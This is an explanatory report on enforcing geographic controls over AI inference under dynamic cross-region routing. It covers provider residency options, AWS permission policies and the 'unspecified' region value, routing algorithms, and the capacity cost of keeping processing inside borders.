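# Can geographic controls on AI inference be enforced when providers route requests dynamically?

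## What geographic controls on AI inference try to control

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer a request. A geographic control on inference is a rule, contract term or technical limit that depends on the location of the data, the chips, the company behind the service or the person using it. Governments adopt such controls to keep medical records under their own law or to keep computing power away from foreign militaries, and businesses write them into contracts with their suppliers. Large providers use dynamic routing, which sends each request to a data center that has free capacity at that moment and may be in another country.

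### One request from Lyon

Doctors at a hospital in Lyon might draft discharge letters with an application from a US software company. The application sends their notes to a large language model run by a cloud provider. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. The provider keeps copies of the model in several countries, and any copy can process the request.

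The model reads the notes as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. Each token is a whole word or a fragment. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference for lawmakers from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, splits "unbelievable" into "un," "believe" and "able." The model writes the letter by predicting one token after another, and providers often charge by the token. The model's ability to predict tokens lies in its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, describes weights as valuable intellectual property because the rest of a model is often easier for a rival to reconstruct. Each data center that answers requests needs a copy of the weights. The hospital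 has no copy because the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers only the interface.

Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, such as Frankfurt or Oregon. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines a region as "a physical location around the world where we cluster data centers." The source region receives the hospital's request, and the destination region does the computing. When the two differ, Amazon calls this cross-region inference, a convenient term for the same practice at any provider.

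A provider can store data in one country and process it in another. Stored data, or data at rest, stays on a disk for days or years, while a prompt being processed is held in chip memory, usually for seconds. According to Microsoft's documentation for its AI service, data at rest stays in the geography the customer chose, but a "global" deployment may process prompts in any region of the company's Azure cloud. A salesperson could therefore truthfully assure the hospital that its data rests in France even if its prompts are processed in Texas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate settings for storage and processing on its own platform. According to company documentation quoted in August by the German trade site KIberblick in *EU-Region für Claude* (2026), the processing setting offered "us" and "global," while the storage setting offered only "us."

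### Four locations

The Lyon request therefore has four locations, and each can change while the others stay put.

The user is in Lyon, but the server and its chips are wherever the router sent the notes. Microsoft sells an option between one region and the whole world, called a data zone. By September 2026 it came in US, EU and Asia Pacific versions, according to the Japanese site Timewell. As of May 2026, the EU version covered regions in nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the European Union, although Microsoft said on its data privacy page that prompts might go to "any other European Union Member Nation."

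The operator is headquartered in the United States, but several companies can share that role. The software vendor, the cloud provider and the model's developer may all have some control over the notes. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic remained the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs when Microsoft began to offer Claude models on its own infrastructure.

Geographic controls also try to limit where copies of data are stored. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, AWS stores data only in the source region by default, but if it keeps prompts and outputs to detect abuse, it stores them in the destination region. A request that arrives in Paris and runs in Frankfurt may therefore leave a copy in Frankfurt.

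Dynamic routing changes where the server is and sometimes where copies remain. It does not move the doctor in Lyon or the headquarters in America, so it does not weaken a control that depends on either location, though that control may have other problems.

### Four kinds of control

Lawyers call a fact that ties an activity to a country's law a "connecting factor." Controls on inference differ mainly in which connecting factor they use.

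| Kind of control | Fact it depends on | That fact in the Lyon example | Can routing change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Place where the provider processes or stores data | Any country with a copy of the model | Yes |
| Export controls on chips | Place of the chips, and who buys or uses them | The chips in whichever data center answers | Routing changes which chips answer; no chip moves |
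| Access restrictions | Location or nationality of the user | A doctor in Lyon, probably French | No |
| Corporate jurisdiction | Home country of the operator | The United States | Only if another company runs the destination |

Data residency is a promise about where data is stored, where it is processed, or both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls the promise about processing "jurisdiction-bounded inference" and reports that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell some version of it. The paper rates it as deployable today, which means that commercial products exist but doesn't measure how far anyone can rely on them.

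Export controls on AI chips were first based on the chip's destination. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, with foreign military and intelligence services in mind. In 2023 it added a worldwide license requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule therefore covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, notes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the controls restrict selling chips to China but do not clearly cover remote access, in which a customer there rents the same computing power over a network.

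Access restrictions depend on the user's location or citizenship. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of supported countries. In a 2026 letter, the US Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Such a rule would apply to a French doctor both at home in Lyon and at a conference in Boston. According to IAPS, the letter did not make clear whether using a model remotely, without receiving its weights, counted as a transfer, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

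Corporate jurisdiction follows the company, so under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, American authorities can demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even when its servers are abroad. This bears on data sovereignty, which customers often confuse with residency. Sovereignty concerns which state can compel access to data, wherever the data is. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed inference, distinguishes where processing occurs, who controls the systems, and what an adversary can learn. An institution can keep every prompt inside its own country and still expose the readable text to a cloud administrator or in a diagnostic log. Ansari cites a further layer from Hawkins and colleagues, the nationality of the company that supplied the chips. A French-owned cloud in Paris that runs on Nvidia hardware is French by territory and provider but American by chip vendor.

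### The premise that chips are easy to find

Controls on chips draw on a line of research called compute governance, which is based on the premise that computing power, or "compute", is a good place to regulate AI because it relies on physical objects. Officials can count chips and find the buildings that house them, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest early statement of this premise. They argued that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Their example of detectability is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that AWS had announced. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before any networking, storage or cooling.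 A load of that size requires a large building, permits and an allocation of power, all of which leave traces. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can shut others out, if necessary by disconnecting it, and quantifiable because chips "can be counted." The supply chain is concentrated because TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML.

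Later work mostly supports the claim that outsiders can find large sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) drew on public sources to review 775 data centers outside the United States. A satellite-imagery specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described following the construction of very large data centers through commercial images and announcements of chip purchases. The research group Epoch AI maintains public datasets of chip owners and frontier data centers, both cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the supply-chain argument that a registry of individual chips is more practical than one for an ordinary commodity, because fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the relevant generations in 2023.

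Some researchers disagree about which object to track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected hidden data centers to be hard to spot and noted that developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. They preferred to track chips from the factory onward. This disagreement is about how to build the map, and even a complete map would leave the Lyon question open.

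### Why a map of chips does not locate a request

Even if a regulator had a registry of the serial number, owner and address of every advanced chip in Frankfurt, Zurich and Virginia, it would not show where a particular request was processed. If a router sent one doctor's notes to Frankfurt at 9:00 and another's to Virginia at 9:01, the registry would stay the same, because it records possession, which changes over months, and a request takes only seconds. The chips in Frankfurt also serve many other customers at the same time, so even an inspector at the machine would not learn whose notes it was processing.

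Sastry and colleagues conceded that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it. For that, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems. They also thought it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a given copy of a model, since one copy may need only a few dozen chips. Yet the total amount of inference is enormous. They cited an Nvidia estimate from around 2021, well before the present scale of use, that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work. Methods that look for a single big installation are poorly suited to inference because the work can be spread across many small groups of chips.

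Dynamic routing makes it harder to tell where a request ran. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a "global" request can go to any of Amazon's commercial regions, including ones the customer never enabled. A map of those regions would show the hospital where its request could have run, but not which region handled it. Some decentralized networks, Ansari notes, split a single request among machines in different places, so it has more than one location.

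The cloud provider can know this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check identities and report suspicious payments. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal is persuasive for large training runs, because billing data and basic hardware measurements are probably enough to distinguish training from inference and estimate how much computing power a customer has used. It does not cover the Lyon request, because the paper focuses more on the legal entity that owns the data centers than on their physical location, and it excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, though it acknowledges that the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate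 them.

Regulation has also tended to focus on training. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari points out that neither threshold attaches any obligation to inference.

### What counts as enforcement

Enforcing a geographic control requires a text that defines the obligation, a way for someone other than the provider to detect a breach, and a penalty when a breach is found. A provider may keep every prompt in Europe for years without any enforcement. Its software for blocking foreign destinations may work exactly as described, but the customer still has only the provider's word for it.

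If the hospital's contract reads "processing in the EU only," the parties still have to settle whether a data center in Zurich qualifies and whether a copy the provider keeps for abuse detection counts as processing. They also have to decide what happens if the provider adds regions to its EU zone, which Microsoft reserves the right to do without prior notice.

Detecting violations is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe verification as anything that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, and they call monitoring all inference a difficult task. The doctor in Lyon sees a finished letter, which looks the same whether it was generated in Frankfurt or Virginia. Amazon's customers get a log entry naming the region where each cross-region request ran, but AWS writes that entry itself. Heim and colleagues raised the same concern about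 AI regulation in general, which they wrote often relies on self-reporting by companies with growing incentives to obscure the results.

Penalties can be imposed only if someone detects the violation and identifies the company liable for it. The hospital's contract is with the software vendor, which runs neither the router nor the chips. Even with proof that a request was routed through Virginia, lawyers would still have to work out which company had promised what to whom.

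## How a provider chooses where a request runs

The Lyon notes pass through several machines before reaching a model, and those machines may be in different countries. Suppose the software vendor uses Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from Anthropic and other developers. The vendor's program calls Bedrock in Paris and allows processing in any region on Amazon's EU list.

### The path of one letter

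The vendor chose Paris as the source region, which a programmer sets with a line of code. The doctor's location plays no part. If the vendor ran its servers in Virginia and called Bedrock there, the notes would cross the Atlantic before any routing began. Amazon's geographic limit would then keep them in the US, because it restricts requests made there to US regions.

The notes arrive over an encrypted connection at an endpoint, the network address where the program sends its requests. The text becomes readable once a machine decrypts it, so that machine's location matters. Amazon's endpoint in this case is in Paris. When the customer uses Google Cloud's worldwide endpoint, Google decrypts the notes as close to the client as possible, which for Lyon would probably mean France or a neighboring country even if the model ran in Iowa. OpenAI relies on the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption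 inside the chosen region, but it commits to this only for its special US and EU addresses.

Next the provider checks who is calling and whether the customer has used up its quota, the amount of work it may request per minute. Bedrock does this in the source region, so France is still the only country involved. For worldwide routing, AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes an extra permission check in which the region is given as "unspecified", so the customer's access rules approve the request without a named destination.

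OpenAI divides the work differently in ChatGPT. A business customer can have "inference residency" in Europe, which keeps the work done by GPUs (the chips that run the model) there. But according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, authentication, routing and the extraction of text from uploaded PDF or Word files may still happen outside the region. If the doctor uploads a scanned history as a PDF, a machine on another continent could extract the text before a GPU in Europe summarizes it. That is a large exception for a hospital, since the extraction step handles the same sentences as the model.

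Many applications also run a filter over the prompt to block harmful content or remove personal details. Since May 2025, Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, has been able to run in a different region from the one that received the request (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference*, 2025). A customer who wants to know where the prompt went has to ask about the filter separately from the model.

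Amazon's router tries the source region first, so when demand is low the request may never leave France. If Paris has no spare capacity and Frankfurt does, the notes go to Germany. AWS encrypts them in transit and sends them over its own network, not the public internet. This protects the notes from interception on the way, but the Frankfurt machine has to decrypt them because the model needs readable tokens.

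The model first reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory called the key-value (KV) cache, a stage known as prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step, a stage known as decode. Providers often keep the cache for a while so the model doesn't have to reread everything to answer a follow-up question. OpenAI may store it in encrypted form on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours, so a processed version of the notes can remain in the country where the GPU is after the request ends.

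The finished letter goes back to Paris, then to the vendor's server, wherever that is, and then to the doctor. AWS writes a log entry in Paris that names Frankfurt. Any copy kept to detect abuse stays in Frankfurt.

### What customers can choose

In autumn 2026, providers sold routing at roughly three geographic scopes: a single location, a country or bloc, and the whole world.

| Provider | One place | Country or bloc | Worldwide | When the customer says nothing about place |
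|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | In-region call | Geographic profiles: US, EU, Asia Pacific (APAC), and for some models Japan or Australia | Global profile | No silent default: the model's name in the request carries the choice |
| Microsoft | Regional deployment | Data Zone: US or EU, according to Microsoft | Global deployment | Customer picks a deployment type; "instant access," which skips that step, may run in any region |
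| Google Cloud | Locational endpoint, in-country only for some models | Multi-region endpoint: US, EU | Global endpoint | The endpoint address decides |
| OpenAI API | None | US, Europe, and the United Arab Emirates for a few models | Standard address | Worldwide |
| Anthropic API | None | US | "global" setting | Worldwide |

Amazon's options are the easiest to tell apart, because a prefix on the model name selects them. In AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a name with no prefix keeps the call in its region, "us." limits processing to a list of American regions, and "global." allows it worldwide. The geographic limit can therefore depend on a few characters in a configuration file. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced the worldwide option, at first for that one model and from five source regions. Customers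 could soon use it from more than twenty.

An Amazon inference profile pairs a model with the regions that may run it. AWS states that the list of regions for a geographic profile will never change. To add a region, AWS creates a new profile under a new name, and customers move to it when they choose. The list for a global profile grows as AWS opens regions. Microsoft can extend its EU zone without notice, so its customers have to keep checking which regions are included, while customers using Amazon's EU profile need to check only once.

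Even a fixed list of destinations depends on where the request starts, as well as the profile. For one older Claude model, the US profile could send a request made in Ohio to Ohio, Virginia or Oregon, but a request made in Oregon only to Oregon or Virginia.

Microsoft's narrower deployment types have exceptions that are easy to miss. For example, its "Developer" deployment, meant for evaluating customized models, may process data in any Azure region and carries no residency guarantee. A hospital that tests a customized model on real notes this way allows Azure to process those notes in any region, whatever deployment type it later buys for everyday use.

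Google's documentation does not always guarantee that a request sent to a regional endpoint will run in that region. *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI* (Lyall and Li, 2026) describes the regional endpoint as restricted to a specific region, such as Iowa. Google Cloud's documentation from October 2026 commits only to keeping a request sent to the Iowa address within the United States. For European addresses, the location depends on the model. Some models run in France or Germany when the customer asks for it, and others run anywhere in Google's EU group of regions. A vendor that picked Google's Paris address for the Lyon hospital would still have to look up the particular model to learn whether the notes stay in France. Google Cloud tells customers of the worldwide endpoint that "you can't control or know which region" handles a request.

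OpenAI's API customers can choose among ten regions, but only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates include processing as well as storage. If a company selects Japan, its data is stored there, but the model may run, and temporarily hold content, elsewhere. The same is true of Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Every region except the United States also requires OpenAI's approval of special data-retention terms. Newer models can support fewer regions. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, support only the US and European options.

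The geographic options for the same Claude model depend on who sells it. Anthropic's API offers one alternative to worldwide routing, a "us" setting that customers can choose for each request. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the response reports where inference ran. A French hospital that wants Claude to run in Europe has to buy it through a cloud company, and Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon and Google as sellers of European processing.

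### Inside a country, inside a bloc, across the world

Routing a request between Virginia, Ohio and Oregon changes the data center and the electricity supplier but keeps the request under US federal law. A provider can route requests within a country only if it has several suitable regions there, which explains why Amazon offers national profiles for the United States, Japan and Australia but not Switzerland.

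AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* presents cross-region inference to users of its Zurich region as a way to reach more models through EU data processing. A Swiss bank that accepts gains capacity, but its prompts may leave Switzerland. A provider's "Europe" can also be wider than the European Union. OpenAI's covers the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, and Microsoft's zone also extends beyond the EU. A customer who sees "EU processing" in a contract should ask for the list of countries. "APAC" is looser still, because Asia-Pacific countries have no common data protection law like the EU's.

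Worldwide routing puts no geographic limit on where a request runs, and customers tend to get it unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic's API sets "global" as the default, and OpenAI does not limit where it processes requests unless the customer uses a regional address. Microsoft calls its worldwide "Global Standard" deployment a common starting point for most workloads, and it releases new models and features to global deployments first. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* recommends the global location to anyone without a security or regulatory reason to choose another. Several providers also charge less for global routing. In Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations, an administrator has to find and switch on the US-only restriction, which only some plans include (Anthropic, *Enable US-only inference for your organization*).

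None of this is hidden, but a geographic limit usually exists because someone at the vendor selected it. The hospital can't tell whether anyone did, because it never sees the vendor's settings.

### Why distance matters so little to the router

Sending ordinary web traffic to another continent makes little sense, because building a web page often takes a few tens of milliseconds of computing and the trip between regions can take up to 200. An LLM request often needs seconds or tens of seconds, so the trip is a small part of the wait, as Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SkyLB*, a router design from a group based mainly at UC Berkeley. A doctor who sends notes to a model can't tell from the speed of the reply whether they went abroad, because an extra fifth of a second is within the ordinary variation.

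Providers send requests abroad because countries are busy at different hours. At ten in the morning in Lyon, when doctors are writing up their rounds, it is four in the morning in Virginia. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations with the users' countries attached. Within a single region, load varied over the day by a factor of between 2.9 and 32.6. Combining five regions evened out the peaks and reduced the factor to about 1.3.

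A provider that can't move requests between regions needs enough GPUs in each region for that region's busiest hour. Because long contracts are much cheaper than hourly rental, providers commit for years, and the machines sit idle at night. Amazon, for example, charged \$98.32 an hour on demand for a machine with eight H100 chips and \$37.56 an hour on a three-year commitment. Xia and colleagues calculated from the WildChat trace that buying for the combined peak of all regions would cost 40.5 percent less than buying for each region's own peak. This makes cross-border routing part of a provider's capacity planning, not just an emergency measure.

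### How the router picks

For the person waiting, the delay that matters most is the time until the first word appears. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, a router for models that run in several regions, write it for a given data center *i* as a sum of three terms:

$$T_{\text{first token}}(i) = T_{\text{network}}(i) + T_{\text{queue}}(i) + T_{\text{prefill}}(\text{tokens not cached at } i)$$

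The network term is the round-trip time to the data center, and the queue term is the wait behind earlier requests. The prefill term is the time to process the prompt, which is shorter when the data center has already cached part of it. If 90 percent of a 100,000-token prompt is cached, the model processes only 10,000 tokens.

For the Lyon letter, suppose that Paris is busy and that Frankfurt and Virginia are idle. Virginia has also just handled another request that began with the same long instructions from the vendor.

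| Data center | Network (ms) | Queue (ms) | Prefill (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 900 | 300 | 1,210 |
| Frankfurt | 20 | 0 | 300 | 320 |
| Virginia | 90 | 0 | 30 | 120 |

If the router can use all three data centers, it sends the notes to Virginia. If it is limited to an EU list, it sends them to Frankfurt, and the doctor waits another 200 milliseconds. A geographic limit works by removing data centers from the table before the router adds up the columns. If that step fails, nothing else in the calculation will keep the notes in Europe, because the formula doesn't include country.

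Counting the requests at each machine is a poor way to measure its queue, because one request may finish in a second with little memory while another takes half a minute and fills several gigabytes with its KV cache. Xia and colleagues found that the same GPU running the same model could hold anywhere from 20 to 50 requests, depending on their length. When a router assigned requests to machines in turn, some machines used up to 2.64 times as much memory as others.

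The SkyLB system treats a machine as unavailable if it has any request waiting that it can't yet start, because that means its memory is full. Each region has its own router. A request joins a queue at the nearest router and runs locally if any local machine is available. The router looks for other regions with free machines and short queues only when every local machine is full. It picks the one that has already processed the longest matching beginning of the prompt, and that region's router chooses the machine.

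GORGO adds up the three terms, with tuned weights, and picks the location with the lowest total, with no preference for the home region. A distant data center holding the right cache can therefore get the request while a nearby machine sits idle. How often prompts cross borders depends largely on this design choice, since SkyLB sends a request away only when the home region is full, while GORGO does so whenever another location looks faster. Bedrock's routing, as described in AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*, resembles SkyLB's. The service tries the source region "when possible," and then considers each region's spare capacity, the delay and whether the model is available there, though Amazon doesn't give the weights. Google's multi-region endpoint for Claude looks first for the region that holds the cached prompt, as Lyall and Li explain,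 and goes to the next available region in the same geography if that one is under heavy load. A long conversation on Google's endpoint may therefore be tied to one country for as long as the cache lasts, and then move.

### What the designs gained in tests

Xia and colleagues ran SkyLB with up to twelve copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each on a single modest GPU, spread over the United States, Europe and Asia. They report 1.12 to 2.06 times the throughput of existing routers, delays lower by factors of 1.74 to 6.30, and a 25 percent lower total cost than serving each region's requests locally. I take the cost figure more seriously than the delays. For four of the five systems they compared against, they put the only router in the United States, so requests from Europe and Asia had to travel there first. Some of SkyLB's advantage in delay therefore comes from having a router near the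 user, which large providers already have.

Toniolo and colleagues used fewer machines but more realistic traffic, with long, multi-turn conversations modeled on a week of production use and prompts averaging about 18,000 tokens. They placed a router in Ashburn, Virginia, and a copy of a mid-sized model in each of Ashburn, Frankfurt and Seoul. They tuned the router's weights on one half-hour of traffic and tested them on two others. Compared with a rule that always returns a conversation to the same machine, their router delivered the slowest 5 percent of first tokens 6.9 to 15.5 percent sooner and the slowest 5 percent of complete answers 14.3 to 30.9 percent sooner.

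The gains depended on spare capacity. In a separate test that replayed traffic at several speeds, full speed overloaded the machines, and GORGO's slowest first tokens took 8.3 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for the simple rule.

In one failed run, a tuning program told to minimize the delay before the first token learned to ignore the queue. It sent every request to Ashburn, the nearest site, and none to Frankfurt or Seoul. First tokens came 17 percent sooner than with the next-best method, but complete answers came much later. Tuning for speed had unintentionally reduced the number of countries processing the data from three to one. An engineer could just as easily make the opposite change, and a customer with a worldwide setting would not be notified of either.

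Carbon emissions are a newer reason to move requests. The carbon released per unit of electricity differs by more than a factor of ten between places and times, and the cleanest location changes with the wind and sun. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) simulated a router that accounts for this in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*. Every few moments, a central program collects each data center's batch size, queue, memory use and share of time spent reading prompts, along with the carbon intensity of its local grid, and sends this information to the regional routers. The best version cut emissions by up to 60 percent compared with assigning requests to data centers in turn, and missed its delay targets for 3 percent of requests on average. A cruder version that favored clean electricity cut emissions about as much but missed the targets for up to 55 percent of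 requests.

These results come from a simulator that the team calibrated on measurements of real GPUs, and the savings shrank as the system grew busier. Topcu and colleagues describe four earlier carbon-aware designs that fix a plan for 15 minutes to an hour at a time. Under such designs, processing locations would change somewhat less often than under one that decides request by request. If providers adopt either approach, cloudy weather in one country will give them a reason to process its residents' prompts in another. Topcu and colleagues note that data-placement rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit where requests may go.

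All of these routers act on information that is seconds old and soon lost. GORGO refreshes its readings from each site every 30 seconds, and Topcu and colleagues found that how often the router gets an update affects how many requests meet their delay targets. Toniolo and colleagues note that the caches and queues at any moment depend on the router's earlier choices, so a log of requests made under one set of weights doesn't contain the conditions that other weights would have produced. Even with the provider's routing software and a full list of prompts, an inspector couldn't work out afterward that the Lyon letter went to Frankfurt unless something had recorded the destination at the time.

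## Keeping routing inside a border, and what it costs

To keep the Lyon notes in Europe, the provider has to remove data centers outside Europe from the router's list. It can set the list in advance or check the customer's permissions each time a request arrives. It can also withhold the model's weights or the decryption keys for the data from sites outside Europe, so that a misrouted request fails.

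### Fixed lists

Amazon's EU profile is a fixed list of regions that a customer can print with one command. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 called from Zurich, it covers Zurich, Stockholm, Paris, Milan, Frankfurt, Ireland and Spain. In the sample output in AWS's guide for Swiss customers, the description at the top omits Zurich, the only region outside the EU, although the full list below includes it. An auditor who copied the description would therefore leave out Switzerland.

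A profile's prefix only roughly indicates where AWS may process a request. When a program in Canada calls the US profile for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, AWS may process the request in Canada or the United States.

Customers can't remove individual regions from a geographic profile. To use one, a program needs permission for the profile and for the model in the source region and every destination region. If the company's policy blocks even one destination, the request fails. A vendor that trusts France and Germany but has doubts about Spain therefore has to accept Spain or give up the EU profile.

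### Amazon's policies and the value "unspecified"

Amazon checks permissions at two levels. Identity policies grant rights to individual users and programs. Service control policies apply to all of a company's accounts, and a denial there overrides any lower-level permission. Many companies use service control policies to block regions where they don't operate.

A service control policy usually compares the region named in a request with a list. With a geographic profile, AWS checks the name of each destination region. With a global profile there is no destination to name, so AWS uses the value "unspecified." The table applies the rules in AWS's documentation to a vendor that calls Bedrock from Paris and has every other permission it needs.

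| Vendor's organization policy | Call through the EU profile | Call through the global profile |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every region except Paris | Fails, because the policy blocks the other EU destinations | Fails, because "unspecified" is not on the list |
| Blocks every region except the EU profile's destinations | Runs in one of those destinations | Fails |
| Same list, with "unspecified" added | Runs in one of those destinations | Runs in any commercial region |
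| Blocks only Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, by name | Runs in one of the EU profile's destinations | Runs in any commercial region, including those three |
| Blocks "unspecified" for global profiles | Runs in one of the EU profile's destinations | Fails |

The policy in the top row stops legitimate work. Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment*, a post from a Japanese cloud consultancy, reproduces the error from one case, in which a call from Amazon's data-science tool failed because the company's policy blocked Ohio, a possible destination for the request. AWS's *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error* tells customers with this problem to change their permissions. A developer who does this in a hurry may permit more than the task needs.

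For global profiles, the quick fix is to add "unspecified" to the approved list. AWS publishes an example labeled "DenyAllOutsideApprovedRegions," which lists three American regions and "unspecified." This policy lets Bedrock requests run in any commercial region in the world, though someone reading the label and the region names would take it for a US-only policy.

The fourth row is more dangerous because no call fails. Blocking the American regions by name has no effect on global calls, because Amazon compares the blocked names with "unspecified" and finds no match. An administrator who sees every call succeed may conclude that the block works.

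Amazon's recommended block, in the last row, denies "unspecified" for any profile whose name begins with "global." It holds even if someone later grants the missing permissions by accident. *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, Amazon guidance reposted by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, adds a stricter policy that rejects every profile whose name doesn't start with "us." A French vendor could write the same rule with "eu."

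### Similar controls at other providers

Microsoft's customers can stop anyone from creating a given type of deployment, but Microsoft's sample rule for this covers one type at a time. Blocking Global Standard still allows Global Provisioned, Global Batch and Developer deployments, all of which may process data in any Azure region, so an administrator has to block each of them. Instant access involves no deployment, so a rule about deployments may not apply to it.

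Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, prefers rules that block worldwide deployments over written instructions for staff. A company may agree to use the data zone for production systems, but someone under deadline pressure could still set up a worldwide deployment that nobody notices until an inventory months later. A blocking rule would give that person an error immediately.

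On Anthropic's platform, an administrator can set a default location and a list of allowed locations. A request can override the default, but Anthropic returns an error if the request names a location that is not on the list. If a company sets the default to "us" but leaves "global" on the list, a request can still choose "global". In Claude Enterprise, owners and anyone whose role includes managing privacy settings can switch US-only processing on or off. Anthropic says the setting does not affect connected services such as Slack, which process data on their own machines.

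Google lets administrators block chosen endpoint addresses across an organization. Google Cloud's *Restrict endpoint usage* warns that such policies "are not data residency commitments." The block controls which address a program may call. Google refers customers to its service terms for its commitments about where data is stored.

### When the local machines are full

Suppose every suitable GPU in Europe is busy. If the limit fails closed, the provider rejects the Lyon request or holds it in a queue, and the doctor waits or types the letter by hand. If it fails open, the provider sends the notes outside Europe, and the doctor gets the letter on time without learning where it was written.

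Most restricted products reject requests they cannot serve within the border rather than route them outside it. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all suggest looser geographic limits to customers who run short of capacity. AWS warned in September 2025 that it may restrict requests at peak times, and recommended cross-region inference to avoid this. Google Cloud says its worldwide endpoint reduces "resource exhausted" errors. When a region has no reserved capacity left, Microsoft suggests trying another region or the worldwide version.

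The provider decides which of these behaviors to sell, and the vendor's programmers choose among them, usually long before any shortage. The vendor can also build its own fallback, such as a program that tries the EU profile and, if it gets an error, repeats the request through the global one. The EU profile still fails closed, but the application fails open, and the hospital cannot see this. An organization policy that blocks global profiles would stop the second attempt, so it is most useful when the region is full and an engineer wants to stop the errors.

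Providers can also build failing open into a product, as Microsoft did with the peak-load exception for its Copilot assistant.

Microsoft halves the price for customers who submit requests in bulk and accept a 24-hour target for completing them, and it sells a version that keeps processing inside the EU zone. A hospital could use this for work that can wait, such as coding last month's medical records, but not for a patient who is being discharged in a few hours.

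Worldwide routing doesn't always protect a vendor from an outage. Microsoft warns that an interruption in the primary region of a worldwide or data zone deployment affects all traffic initially routed there.

### How many machines a border costs

Requests arrive irregularly, so a provider needs more servers than its average load. The random swings grow more slowly than the load does, which makes a large shared pool more efficient than several small ones. Queueing theorists estimate the spare capacity with a rule called square-root staffing:

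$$\text{servers needed} = R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

Here, a server is anything that handles one request at a time. *R* is the load, the average number of requests in progress. If ten letters arrive every second and each takes ten seconds, *R* is 100. The factor β sets the quality of service. In the standard model, about 22 percent of requests wait when β is 1, and about 3 percent wait when β is 2.

Take four regions with a load of 100 each and β = 2. Each region needs 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 servers, so the four need 480. A shared pool has a load of 400 and needs 400 + 2 × 20 = 440. Separating the regions costs 40 extra servers, or 9 percent. The penalty depends heavily on size:

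| Load in each of four regions | Servers, kept separate | Servers, one pool | Extra cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 33% |
| 100 | 480 | 440 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 40,800 | 40,400 | 1% |

The penalty for keeping routing inside a border is very small for a popular model in a large country. It is largest for rarely used models and small countries, where a provider has good reason to offer only worldwide routing.

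So far, all four regions have been equally busy at the same moment. If they are instead six hours apart, each might have a load of 100 in its busiest quarter of the day, 60 in the quarters on either side and 20 at night. Regions that can't share still need 120 servers each for their busiest hours, or 480 in total. The combined load is always 100 + 60 + 20 + 60 = 240, so a shared pool needs 240 + 2√240, or about 271 servers, which is 44 percent fewer. These loads are invented, but Xia and colleagues reached a similar figure, 40.5 percent, from real chatbot conversations.

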